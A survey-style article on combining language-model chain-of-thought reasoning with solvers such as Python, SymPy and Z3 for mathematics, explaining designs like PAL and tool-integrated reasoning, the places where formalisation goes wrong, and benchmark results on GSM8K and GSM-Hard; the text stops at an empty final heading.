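# Chain-of-thought reasoning combined with solvers: do hybrid systems close the gap in mathematics and science?

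## What are chain of thought and solvers, and what gap should combining them close?

A hybrid system combines a language model with one or more solvers, which are external programs that compute, search or check by fixed rules. The model reads a problem in ordinary language, reasons about it in written steps (its chain of thought) and passes part of the work to a solver, such as a sum to a Python interpreter or a finished proof to a proof checker. Researchers combine the two because they fail in different ways. A language model can handle almost any wording of a question but makes mistakes in long calculations. A solver calculates reliably, but it accepts only its own formal notation and does not check whether that input matches the original question.

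### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model is a large neural network that takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next word. In their example, the text "So long and thanks for" yields 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and less for "your" and "that". To write, the software picks a word at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long answer takes thousands of rounds.

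The model does mathematics by the same process. Training on text makes "2" a likely continuation of "The square root of 4 is", and the model has no separate calculating unit. Whatever the model writes also becomes part of its input for the next step, so it can help for it to write more than the answer alone.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model will write one if the prompt (the text a user supplies) contains a few worked examples. In the paper's illustration, the model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the same example included its steps, the model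 wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

Eight worked examples of this kind more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gain. To check whether the extra tokens simply gave the network more computation, they had the model write a row of dots instead of steps. To check whether the steps only helped the model recall relevant facts, they put the steps after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no chain at all, so the gain seems to depend on writing the steps in words before the answer.

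Developers have since trained models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct outputs), to write long chains of thought without any worked examples in the prompt. Early examples of these reasoning models include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

### Why exact calculation is hard for a token predictor

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that language models remain unreliable at plain arithmetic, though they have helped to solve olympiad problems and have produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and asked for the products without intermediate steps or tools. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, got 56.4% right overall and 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and 92.7% of its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct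 digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of carries rose, except for the largest products, where few cases had no carries to compare with.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path inside the network computed an approximate total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's written explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it did the sum.

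Language models' arithmetic errors probably have several causes. Most models split numbers into tokens as they do words, from left to right in chunks of up to three digits, whereas carries run from right to left. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the plausible next token that training rewards with a derivation that is valid as a whole. Multiplication adds a further difficulty, because the hundreds digit of a product of two three-digit numbers depends on three digit products plus any carries from the columns to the right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that standard training does not lead transformers, the usual network design for language models, to learn such long-range dependencies. This is consistent with the pattern described in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), in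 which models do notably badly on the middle digits of a product.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the dependency comes from the layout of the computation and not from multiplication itself, since each step of long multiplication on paper needs only two digits and a carry. The two positions can be reconciled. A model that must give the product at once faces the long-range version of the task, but writing out the partial products brings the task closer to long multiplication on paper, which would explain much of why a chain of thought helps.

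Longer reasoning can make a model's arithmetic more accurate, but it can take thousands of tokens to do what a pocket calculator does directly. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight large models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, with instructions not to use any tool. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications exactly right on its minimal reasoning setting, using about 21 tokens each, and 97.8% on its highest setting, using about 8,700 tokens each. Gemini 2.5 Pro used nearly 12,000 tokens per multiplication and got 42.2% right. On the standard deviation of a list of two to five numbers, GPT-5 got only 34.4% right on its highest setting. Kreitner and colleagues could not see inside the commercial systems, so they treat these scores as upper bounds.

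### What solvers take in and return

The main kinds of solver differ in what they accept and what comes back.

| Solver | Takes in | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreter, such as Python | A program | The program's output, or an error message |
| Algebra system | A symbolic expression or equation | An exact simplification, derivative, integral or solution |
| Constraint or logic solver | Variables with conditions on them, or facts and rules | Values that meet every condition, a report that none exist, or a verdict on whether a statement follows |
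| Proof checker, such as Lean | A formal statement and a proof of it | Acceptance if every step follows by the rules of the logic, otherwise an error |
| Domain tool | A query in the notation of one field, such as a chemical formula | A quantity or record from that field, such as a molar mass |

In a hybrid system, the language model translates the problem from ordinary language into code, equations or logic that a solver can use. This translation is called formalisation. In the simplest arrangement, the model translates the problem and then the solver solves it. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes this two-stage arrangement for logic solvers, theorem provers and planning programs. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model instead calls a solver repeatedly, reads each result and continues its chain of thought from there.

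### Planning and execution

A solver's guarantee covers only the formal problem it receives, which may not be the right one. A word problem from GSM8K shows the difference. Courtney went to a concert and counted 48 people. Kelly, who was also there, says Courtney overstated the true number by 20%. If Kelly is right, how many people came?

Planning is working out which operations a problem needs, and execution is carrying them out. Here, Courtney's figure of 48 is 20% more than the true number of people, x, so 1.2x = 48 and x = 48 / 1.2 = 40. A tempting mistake is to take 20% off Courtney's figure, which gives 48 × 0.8 = 38.4. Either calculation can be written as a one-line program, and Python will evaluate it accurately even if the plan is wrong.

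Language models do make this mistake. In an example from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the model Qwen2-7B-Instruct makes no arithmetic error in reaching 38.4, then rounds to 38 because the number of people must be whole. A version of the same model with extra training in self-correction also reaches 38.4, but it treats the fraction as a sign of a mistake, goes back and gets 40. Having copies of a model debate does not always prevent the mistake. In an example from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), one of two copies starts with the correct equation and the answer 40, then adopts the other's interpretation, and the debate ends at 38.

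The fraction is a lucky clue that the plan is wrong. A constraint solver given the extra condition that x is a whole number would at least report that x = 48 × 0.8 has no solution. But if Courtney had counted 60 people, the same wrong plan would have given 48 instead of the correct 50, and a solver would have found no contradiction.

A chain of thought can fail because of its plan or its arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains of thought from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They judged 46% of them almost correct, with a calculator error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step, and found major errors of understanding or coherence in the other 54%. A calculator could have fixed only some of the 46%. The sample is small and the model dates from 2022, so these proportions will not carry over to current models. Later experiments separate planning from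 execution by comparing models that only write a program with models that also have it run.

Some errors belong to neither category. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, the model is given a problem about two daughters planting flowers. It sets up the equation correctly, finds 10 flowers in total, halves that to 5 each, and then gives 6 as its final answer.

### From STUDENT to program-aided prompting

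The division of labour is much older than language models. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow, a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky at MIT, described a program called STUDENT in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*. It accepted algebra word problems in a restricted subset of English, broke them into simple "kernel" sentences, turned those into simultaneous equations and solved them. If it got stuck, it asked the user for more information. It also reported any assumption it had made about ambiguous wording, unlike a model that silently decides what the 20% refers to in Courtney's problem.

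STUDENT could handle only the limited English that its hand-written rules covered. Yang and colleagues describe symbolic AI, the tradition STUDENT belonged to, as the foundation of the field until the 1990s, and say it struggled with scale and messy real-world input. Neural networks, which have roughly the opposite strengths, later took over. From 2017, some researchers trained networks to write out their reasoning on word problems in ordinary language, while others had them produce formal expressions. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting got models to write out their reasoning without special training. Within the year, program-aided prompting had the model write its reasoning as Python code, which an interpreter then runs.

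### The benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence on hybrid systems comes from a few types of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

- Bare arithmetic: exact calculations with no story around them, like the multiplications above.
- Grade-school word problems: a few steps of arithmetic inside a short story. GSM8K, with 1,319 test questions, is the best known; SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are others.
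- Competition and examination mathematics: harder problems with a definite final answer, such as the 5,000 test questions of MATH, or 385 from China's 2023 university entrance examination.
- Logic and constraint puzzles: sets of clues from which one arrangement, or a verdict of true or false, follows.
- Formal proof: theorems in the language of a proof checker, which also does the marking.
- Physics, chemistry and other sciences: problems that need outside knowledge as well as calculation, such as the 272 undergraduate questions of OCW-Courses.
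- Research problems: open questions, for which no answer key exists.

Word problems measure calculation imprecisely because a single mark for the final answer mixes language understanding, planning and computation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) raises this problem about GSM8K in particular. GSM8K does provide for calculator use, since the sample solutions on its Hugging Face page repeat each calculation between double angle brackets, a format that lets a program fill in the result.

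### Which gap?

People who ask whether solvers "close the gap" can mean three different distances.

The simplest gap is the distance to a perfect score, which is 100 minus the model's percentage. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 95.2% on GSM8K, 83.6% on MATH and 23.9% on OCW-Courses, leaving gaps of about 5, 16 and 76 points. Any benchmark result can be used to measure this gap, provided the answer key is right. If 5% of the key is wrong, a system that makes no mistakes will score about 95%.

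Measuring the gap between a system and human experts requires scores from people on the same questions, with known limits on time and tools. Most benchmarks lack such scores, but olympiads have human contestants and medal thresholds. A percentage score alone is not enough, because a system can outscore experts while still far from 100% on a very hard test, or come close to 100% on a test that any expert would find trivial. For research problems, there is no percentage score, and the comparison is with what mathematicians or scientists had achieved before.

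The tool gain is a model's accuracy with a solver minus its accuracy without one, in percentage points. It is the only one of these measures that isolates the solver's contribution, but it is easy to misread. Suppose GPT-5 with a calculator got all of Kreitner and colleagues' multiplications right. The tool gain would be 85.8 points on the minimal reasoning setting but only 2.2 points on the highest, because on the highest setting the model gets nearly all of them right without the calculator, using about 8,700 tokens per multiplication. A small tool gain can therefore mean either that the solver is useless for the task or that the model can do the task alone with more computation. A model can also have a large tool gain and still do poorly. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, it gains 30 points but still fails half the test.

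## How does a problem get from the model to the solver and back?

Suppose a customer buys 50 tickets, some at 12 dollars and the rest at 7 dollars, and pays 460 dollars, including a 10-dollar booking fee. How many of each did the customer buy? Hybrid systems differ in how much of the work the model does before the solver starts, and in whether the solver's output goes back to the model.

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing (its term for formalisation), planning and execution. In a plain chain of thought, the model does all three. An interpreter can take over execution, and a logic solver can take over both planning and execution.

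### One program, run once

The simplest design is program-aided prompting, in which the model writes one program and the printed result is the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, get a model to do this with a prompt containing a few solved problems, in which lines of code accompany the reasoning. The solved problems leave out the final answers, because the interpreter will supply them. Variables have descriptive names, such as "num_apples_in_basket", to keep the code tied to the question. A program for the tickets could look like this:

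```
tickets = 50
paid_for_tickets = 460 - 10                   # 450
cost_if_all_cheap = tickets * 7               # 350
extra = paid_for_tickets - cost_if_all_cheap  # 100
dear_tickets = extra / (12 - 7)               # 20
cheap_tickets = tickets - dear_tickets        # 30
```

This code is imperative, meaning that it sets out step by step how to compute the answer. The model has to come up with the method, which is to price all 50 tickets at 7 dollars and then divide the extra 100 dollars by the difference in price. The interpreter only does a few easy sums and, as in the concert problem, would run a wrong method too.

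Nothing goes back to the model in this design. Gao and colleagues describe it as "a single, post-hoc, execution" and mention that one could instead run the program piece by piece and feed the results back. Sometimes the program's result is not yet the answer. In an example from *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the question asks what time two trains meet, and the program returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. The answer is 1:03 p.m. For such cases, Chen, Ma and colleagues put the result back into a prompt with the question, and the model works out the final answer in words. Only one of their eight datasets, a multiple-choice one, needed this step.

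Running model-written code is also risky, since it could do harm such as deleting files. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* addresses this by blocking the import of additional Python modules, which is crude but adequate for mathematics questions.

### A specification handed to a solver

Declarative code states what must hold and leaves the method to the solver. For the tickets, with x the number at 12 dollars and y the number at 7 dollars, it amounts to three lines:

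```
x + y = 50
12*x + 7*y + 10 = 460
x and y are whole numbers, zero or more
```

A solver combines these lines and returns x = 20 and y = 30, though none of them describes how to find x and y. Ye and colleagues argue that such lines are easier for the model to write than the program above, because each line stays close to a phrase in the question, while the program contains steps that aren't in the question.

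They also define exactly what counts as an answer. If Φ is the set of formal statements, V the variables in them and Q the quantity asked for, then the answer is the value a for which

∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

In words, every assignment of values that satisfies the statements must give Q the value a. In the ticket example, Φ is the three lines, Q is x and a is 20.

A solver can help expose the model's mistakes, because a faulty specification may have no solution or more than one. Suppose the model leaves out the line x + y = 50. Five pairs of values then fit the remaining lines: 6 and 54, 13 and 42, 20 and 30, 27 and 18, and 34 and 6. Ye and colleagues' system can mark such a specification as ambiguous and decline to answer. It can also report that the statements contradict each other, as in their example x = y + 1 and y = x + 1. An ordinary interpreter detects only failures in running the code, so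 an imperative program that tried x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stopped at the first fit, would print 6 and 54 without warning.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, noticed that a model asked for a program tends to write imperative rather than declarative code, even in Prolog, a language designed for stating facts and rules. To counter this, they added a worked example to the prompt that copies each sentence of a problem into a comment and puts its formal version underneath. This raised accuracy in most of their tests.

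Some systems use languages that exist only for specifications, such as MiniZinc, which *CP-SynC* (2026) describes. The user declares variables, constraints and, optionally, a quantity to minimise or maximise, and a compiler passes the result to any of several solvers. *CP-Agent* (2025) uses a Python library called CPMpy for the same purpose. Its prompt tells the model to state constraints instead of writing its own search algorithm, and to test solutions against the problem's requirements. The prompt is under 50 lines long, and an earlier version of about 800 lines did no better.

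*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compares asking a language model for only a MiniZinc model with also asking it for ways to speed up the solver, such as tighter bounds and redundant constraints. Each addition is another statement that has to be true of the original problem. A bound that is slightly too tight can rule out the correct answer, and the solver cannot detect this.

A solver's output may also need translating. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) has a separate stage for this. Fixed rules are enough when the solver returns a verdict such as "entailment", which maps to "true". But for a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, the solver returns "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3", and a model may have to translate this into "the convertible is the oldest".

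### Many rounds of thinking, calling and reading

Tool-integrated reasoning runs in a loop. Call the question q, the text so far c and the i-th step s. One round then consists of two operations:

sᵢ ~ P( · | q, cᵢ₋₁)

cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ sᵢ ⊕ R(sᵢ)

The initial context c₀ is empty. The model generates each step sᵢ from the question and the context so far. The software then runs any code in the step and appends the step and its execution result R(sᵢ) to the context. If a step contains no code, R(sᵢ) is empty, so a plain chain of thought is the special case in which no step calls a solver.

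*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop, in which the model alternates between writing a passage of reasoning and writing a program. The loop ends when the model puts an answer in a box or reaches the limit of three program runs. More recent systems allow many more runs. If a program returns an error message instead of a number, the message goes into the context in the same way.

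In the ticket problem, the loop gives the model a chance to correct its equation. Suppose the model leaves out the booking fee and writes 12x + 7y = 460. The solver returns 22 and 28. In the next step the model can check these numbers against the question. The tickets come to 22 × 12 + 28 × 7 = 460, and the fee brings the total to 470, which is too much. The model corrects the equation, calls the solver again and gets 20 and 30. This works only if the model goes back to the wording of the question, because 22 and 28 satisfy its faulty equation.

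The model only produces text, so other software has to detect the code, stop the model, run the code and insert the output. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, compare two ways to detect the code. In the first, the software waits for a marker that the model writes after its code, but if the model leaves the marker out, the code never runs. They prefer the second, in which the software runs each code block as soon as it closes. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, use the word "harness" for the whole layer of software around a model, including its tools, its memory, its permissions and the loop itself. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex depend on such a layer.

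In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter keeps its variables between calls, so the model can define x once and use it five steps later. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote pieces of code averaging 137 tokens and built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote programs averaging 325 tokens and tended to repeat its definitions each time.

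The loop can also be a conversation. In *ChatCoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the software prompts the model after each piece of reasoning to select a useful tool, such as a calculator or an equation solver. The model either selects one and then supplies the input, or selects no tool and continues reasoning in words. Because chat models continued the conversation after reaching the answer, *ChatCoT* limits the number of turns and then uses a prompt to force a conclusion.

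### A router in front of the solvers

A router chooses where to send each problem. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built one for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer that can run only a small language model. Their router classifies each query, then sends arithmetic to a Python evaluator, algebra to the algebra system SymPy, and logic to a program that applies if-then rules until no new facts appear. Word problems go to the language model, which answers with a chain of thought.

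The sorting uses no language model at query time. The software replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 class labels, such as "number", "operator" or "command word", and keeps at most 15 of these labels. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A finite automaton, which is a small table of states and permitted moves between them, accepts this sequence as arithmetic in under 0.05 milliseconds. If the chosen solver cannot process the query, the software passes it to the model, in most cases first for a very short answer and then for a longer one.

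Sadhu and colleagues report that this beats letting the same small model choose among the same solvers. But the ticket question is a word problem, so their router would send it to the model, which would have to do all the algebra. The router avoids formalisation errors mainly by giving the solvers queries already close to formal. The fallback chain has a similar limitation, because it starts when a solver fails, not when one returns a wrong answer.

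Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLKG*, place the router later. A language model first extracts the entities, rules and constraints from the text and stores them as a graph. The router then picks a solver from the make-up of the graph:

- Z3, a constraint solver from Microsoft, for problems with many constraints, especially arithmetic ones.
- Prover9, a theorem prover, for problems that consist mostly of if-then rules without numbers.
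- Pyke, a lighter rule engine, for direct questions about relations, such as who someone's father is.

Earlier systems such as *LOGIC-LM* fixed one solver for a whole dataset. Here the ticket problem would presumably go to Z3, which suits it well. But the model may already have left out the booking fee, and no choice of solver would restore it.

### What an error message can repair

Most of these designs let the model try again after a failure. In *LOGIC-LM*, the software sends the model its faulty formula, the solver's error message and a few examples of common mistakes with their corrections. The model writes a new version, and this repeats until the error disappears or the attempts run out. He and Wang allow up to ten retries, only for syntax errors, while Fan and colleagues allow three attempts.

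A model might make two mistakes with the tickets by forgetting the fee and writing 12x where Python requires 12*x. Python returns a syntax error, so the model inserts the missing asterisks and runs the program again. The program now outputs 22 and 28, which is wrong because the fee is still missing, but Python reports no error.

An error message depends only on the formal text, and the equation is valid with or without the fee, so the message can't reveal that the fee is missing. Pan and colleagues make the same point about their own system and suggest adding a component that judges whether a formula accurately represents the problem. That component could also misread the question.

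If there is reason to believe that a problem has a solution, a solver's report that none exists can reveal a mistake of meaning rather than syntax. *EMMA* (2026) discusses this for logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver has to match, say, people to houses and hobbies from a list of clues. Because such puzzles always have a solution, it recommends treating a first "infeasible" as a sign of a bug in the encoding. A typical bug is using a bare name such as "biking" both as a hobby and as an activity, so that constraints on one silently affect the other. *EMMA* also warns against dropping clues until the solver finds a solution, since that would solve a different puzzle.

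As with Courtney's 48 people, the whole-number condition catches the missing fee only by chance. If the model omits a fee of F dollars from a bill of 450 + F, the equations give x = 20 + F/5, which is whole only when F is a multiple of 5. The condition would therefore catch the omission of a 9 dollar fee, but it misses the omission of the 10 dollar fee in this problem.

### Where the pipeline can break

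A problem like the ticket question can go wrong at five points on its way to the solver and back.

| Break point | What goes wrong | In the ticket problem | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The model misunderstands the question | It treats the fee as a 10 dollar discount | 24 and 26, no error |
| Formalisation | The code or equations do not match what the model understood | It mentions the fee in its reasoning but not in the equation | 22 and 28, no error |
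| Syntax | The solver cannot parse the input | It writes 12x for 12*x | An error message |
| Solver limits | The input is valid, but the solver is too slow or cannot handle it | The program tries all 2⁵⁰ ways of giving 50 tickets one of two prices | A timeout |
| Interpretation | The output is right and the final answer is not | It reports 30 tickets at 12 dollars | 20 and 30, no error |

Errors in reading a problem can be hard to distinguish from errors in formalising it. If the model writes only code, and the code omits a fee, an observer cannot tell whether the model overlooked the fee or understood it but failed to encode it. A written chain of thought helps to separate the two, although it is not a perfect record of what the network computed. In one failure from *LOGIC-LM*, the model confuses "below" with "above" and produces the constraint Dan > Eve, which could be either kind of error.

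Formalisation errors also include omitting information that the question leaves unsaid. He and Wang show a program that lacks a rule any reader would supply from the meaning of the words. For imperative code, it makes sense to count a bad plan as a formalisation error too, since the plan is part of the program.

Solvers have limits other than running time. The rule engine of Sadhu and colleagues stops after 50 rounds and returns "no" for anything it cannot derive. That is correct for puzzles whose listed facts are complete. If a puzzle also allows "unknown" as an answer, the engine would return "no" even when the facts do not support it.

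A later error in a solution can hide an earlier one. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking a counting problem, and the model used Burnside's lemma, which averages the number of arrangements that each symmetry of an object leaves unchanged. The average has to be a whole number, but the model got 2420/32 = 75.625. It then called Python once, at the end, with the same wrong assumptions in the code. The program rounded the result down to 75, which the model gave as its answer; the correct count is 88. Python reported no error, and the rounding removed the one visible sign that the derivation was wrong.

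## Does a solver help with arithmetic and word problems?

A solver easily beats chain-of-thought reasoning alone on bare arithmetic, because a Python interpreter multiplies ten-digit numbers exactly and almost instantly. It helps less with word problems, where the arithmetic is usually simple and many errors come from misreading the story. In 2022, handing the calculation to Python raised scores on grade-school problems by six to nine points. Models have since become so good at these problems unaided that little of that gain remains, except where the numbers are large.

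### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues tested program-aided prompting (PAL) on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. They reused the worked examples from earlier chain-of-thought research but rewrote the solutions as programs, so a better choice of examples cannot explain their result. Chen and colleagues published program-of-thoughts prompting shortly afterwards, with their own examples. Both groups compared their method with chain-of-thought prompting on the same model.

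| Source | Model | Benchmark | Chain of thought | Program run by Python | Tool gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | GSM8K | 63.1% | 71.6% | 8.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | FinQA (company accounts) | 40.4% | 64.5% | 24.1 |
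| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 92.0% | 97.2% | 5.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | SVAMP | 97.0% | 97.4% | 0.4 |

These comparisons change two things at once. The model writes code instead of prose, and Python does the arithmetic. The next section covers experiments that separate the two.

The gain depends heavily on the size of the numbers. GPT-4 gained almost nothing on SVAMP, which has short problems with small numbers. Codex gained 24 points on FinQA, which has figures in the millions, even though Chen and colleagues counted chain-of-thought answers as correct if they were within 0.1% of the right one. On GSM8K, GPT-4 gained 5.2 of a possible 8 points, so the program removed about two-thirds of its errors.

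A calculator helped much less than a program. Codex scored 63.1% on GSM8K with chain of thought, 65.4% when Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct its arithmetic, and 71.6% when it wrote a program instead. They blame the calculator's small gain on the software's rigid search for calculations to correct, which missed many of them. Programs can also handle work that is awkward in prose, such as repeating a step 50 times or solving a cubic equation. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, programs helped most with equations, repeated steps and counting problems, and made little difference to plain arithmetic, probability and geometry.

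Even then, more computation could replace part of the solver's contribution. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Codex scored 78.0% on GSM8K when it wrote 40 chains of thought for each question and the most common answer won. With 40 programs per question instead, it scored 80.4%, so the gain shrank to 2.4 points.

The method also needs a model that can write code. With the older text-davinci-001, Gao and colleagues scored 26.5% with chains of thought and 8.6% with programs. With a capable model, most remaining errors are ones that Python cannot catch. Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers to questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% the logic was wrong, and 15% had both errors. They judged the other 5% to be correct.

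### GSM-Hard and its strange stories

Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so it hardly tests calculation. To make GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The story and the method stay the same, so a lower score on GSM-Hard should mostly reflect arithmetic errors.

When word problems contained large numbers, Codex's chains of thought often had the right reasoning but the wrong arithmetic. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of answers to the original and altered questions, and in 16 the reasoning was nearly identical. In one pair, a bag costs $140 with a 5% discount, and the model correctly calculates 95% of the price as $133. When the price becomes $3,921,772.0722, the model again takes 95%, but its result is about $5,000 too high. Putting large numbers into the worked examples raised the score only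 from 23.3% to 23.8%.

The replacement also made some of the stories absurd. In one question, a bumper car rink has 75 cars in total, 12 of them red, and the task is to find how many are yellow. The altered version changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but keeps the total at 75. Following the original method gives −46,593,607 yellow cars (Codex's chain of thought answered −55,828,829). In another, Jayden is saving for a $200 camera and already has $2,678,923. The original method gives a large negative number for how much more he needs, when the sensible answer is nothing. On such questions, GSM-Hard therefore rewards calculating without noticing that the question makes no sense, which programs do well.

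The answer key may also contain errors that favor PAL. Recalculating 1,319 answers by hand was impractical, so Gao and colleagues mostly used PAL's own programs. If a program had solved the original question, they put the new number into it and took the output as the correct answer. They checked 25 such programs and found no mistakes, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of around 10%. Any program that got the original question right only by luck would put a wrong answer in the key, and PAL would be the method most likely to give the same wrong answer.

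In one altered question, Marcus buys croissants at $7,808,570 each, 7,808,570 mini quiches and 17,808,570 muffins. The repeated digits suggest that the software replaced every "3" in the text, including the one in "13 muffins". If the program that produced the answer key changed only one of those quantities, the key doesn't match the question.

de Mijolla, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Language hooks*, measured how much the absurd questions matter. Their method keeps the reasoning in prose and checks it as it goes. After each sentence, a small classifier decides whether the sentence contains a calculation. If it does, a language model extracts the sum and the algebra system SymPy checks it. When the sum is wrong, the software corrects the sentence, deletes any text after the calculation and lets the model continue from there.

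De Mijolla and colleagues compared language hooks with PAL and a plain chain of thought on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. On 500 GSM8K questions, the solvers made almost no difference. Language hooks scored 80.0%, the chain of thought 79.8% and PAL 78.8%. On 500 GSM-Hard questions, PAL led, but GPT-3.5 often refused to answer nonsensical questions. They therefore removed every question whose answer was negative or not a whole number, which left 326. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

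| Method | All 500 questions | The 326 kept | The 174 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 44.2% | 53.4% | about 27% |
| PAL | 55.8% | 57.7% | about 52% |
| Language hooks | 52.2% | 58.9% | about 40% |

PAL led language hooks by 3.6 points before filtering and trailed by 1.2 points after it. That deficit is about four questions, so the two methods are best treated as equal on the filtered set. The drop in PAL's lead over the chain of thought, from 11.6 points to 4.3, is more informative. Before filtering, PAL answered 58 more questions correctly than the chain of thought, and about 44 of those were among the questions removed.

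The filter removes some reasonable questions and keeps some absurd ones. A price of $3.75 is a sensible answer even though it is not a whole number, and exact decimals are a good reason to use a solver. Some of PAL's lost advantage may therefore have been real. But language hooks also had exact arithmetic, through SymPy, and still did much worse than PAL on the removed questions, which suggests that the gap came more from refusals and confusion than from calculation. The absurd questions that the filter keeps include Marcus's bill and one in which Hannah smashes the windows of a quarter of 3,977,391 cars, because both answers are whole numbers of dollars.

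### What current models can do without a solver

Current models still often get long multiplication wrong unless they write a great deal. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* describes tests on 10,000 multiplications and measures difficulty as the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 that is 4 × 4 = 16, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 8 × 8 = 64. Curves fitted to the results show GPT-4o getting half the answers right at a difficulty of 53, GPT-5.4 at 69 and Grok 4.20 at 70. The curve for GPT-5.4 implies about 96% accuracy for a three-digit number times a four-digit one, 68% for two four-digit numbers and less than 1% for two five-digit numbers.

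Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. It made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100, equivalent to multiplying two five-digit numbers, and began making them only at around 360, with products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. But it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on a set that they finished in minutes. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is therefore probably mostly due to how much each model wrote. GPT-5's earlier results fit this explanation, since its accuracy on long multiplications also rose steeply with the amount of reasoning.

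Addition is much easier. Kreitner and colleagues found that models performed excellently on it even with little or no reasoning, in an earlier version of *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025). It can still take many tokens. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports an average of 2,702 tokens per attempt at adding ordinary decimal numbers.

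The number of steps matters as well as the size of the numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to add up products of single digits, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. They also failed to multiply 15-digit numbers, even though an answer within 0.5% counted as correct. Patil and colleagues attribute the limit on the number of products to the design of the network, which goes further than their evidence supports. The models they tested, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are not current, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how far long reasoning can extend a model's arithmetic.

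Grade-school word problems need only a few steps with small numbers, so they mostly avoid these limits. As the first section noted, even the small Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct comes within 5 points of a perfect score on GSM8K, which is better than GPT-4 scored with a chain of thought in the tests above. That leaves little for a solver to add, and some of the remaining errors are misreadings of the problem, so GSM8K is no longer a good test of how useful solvers are.

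### A router on a Raspberry Pi

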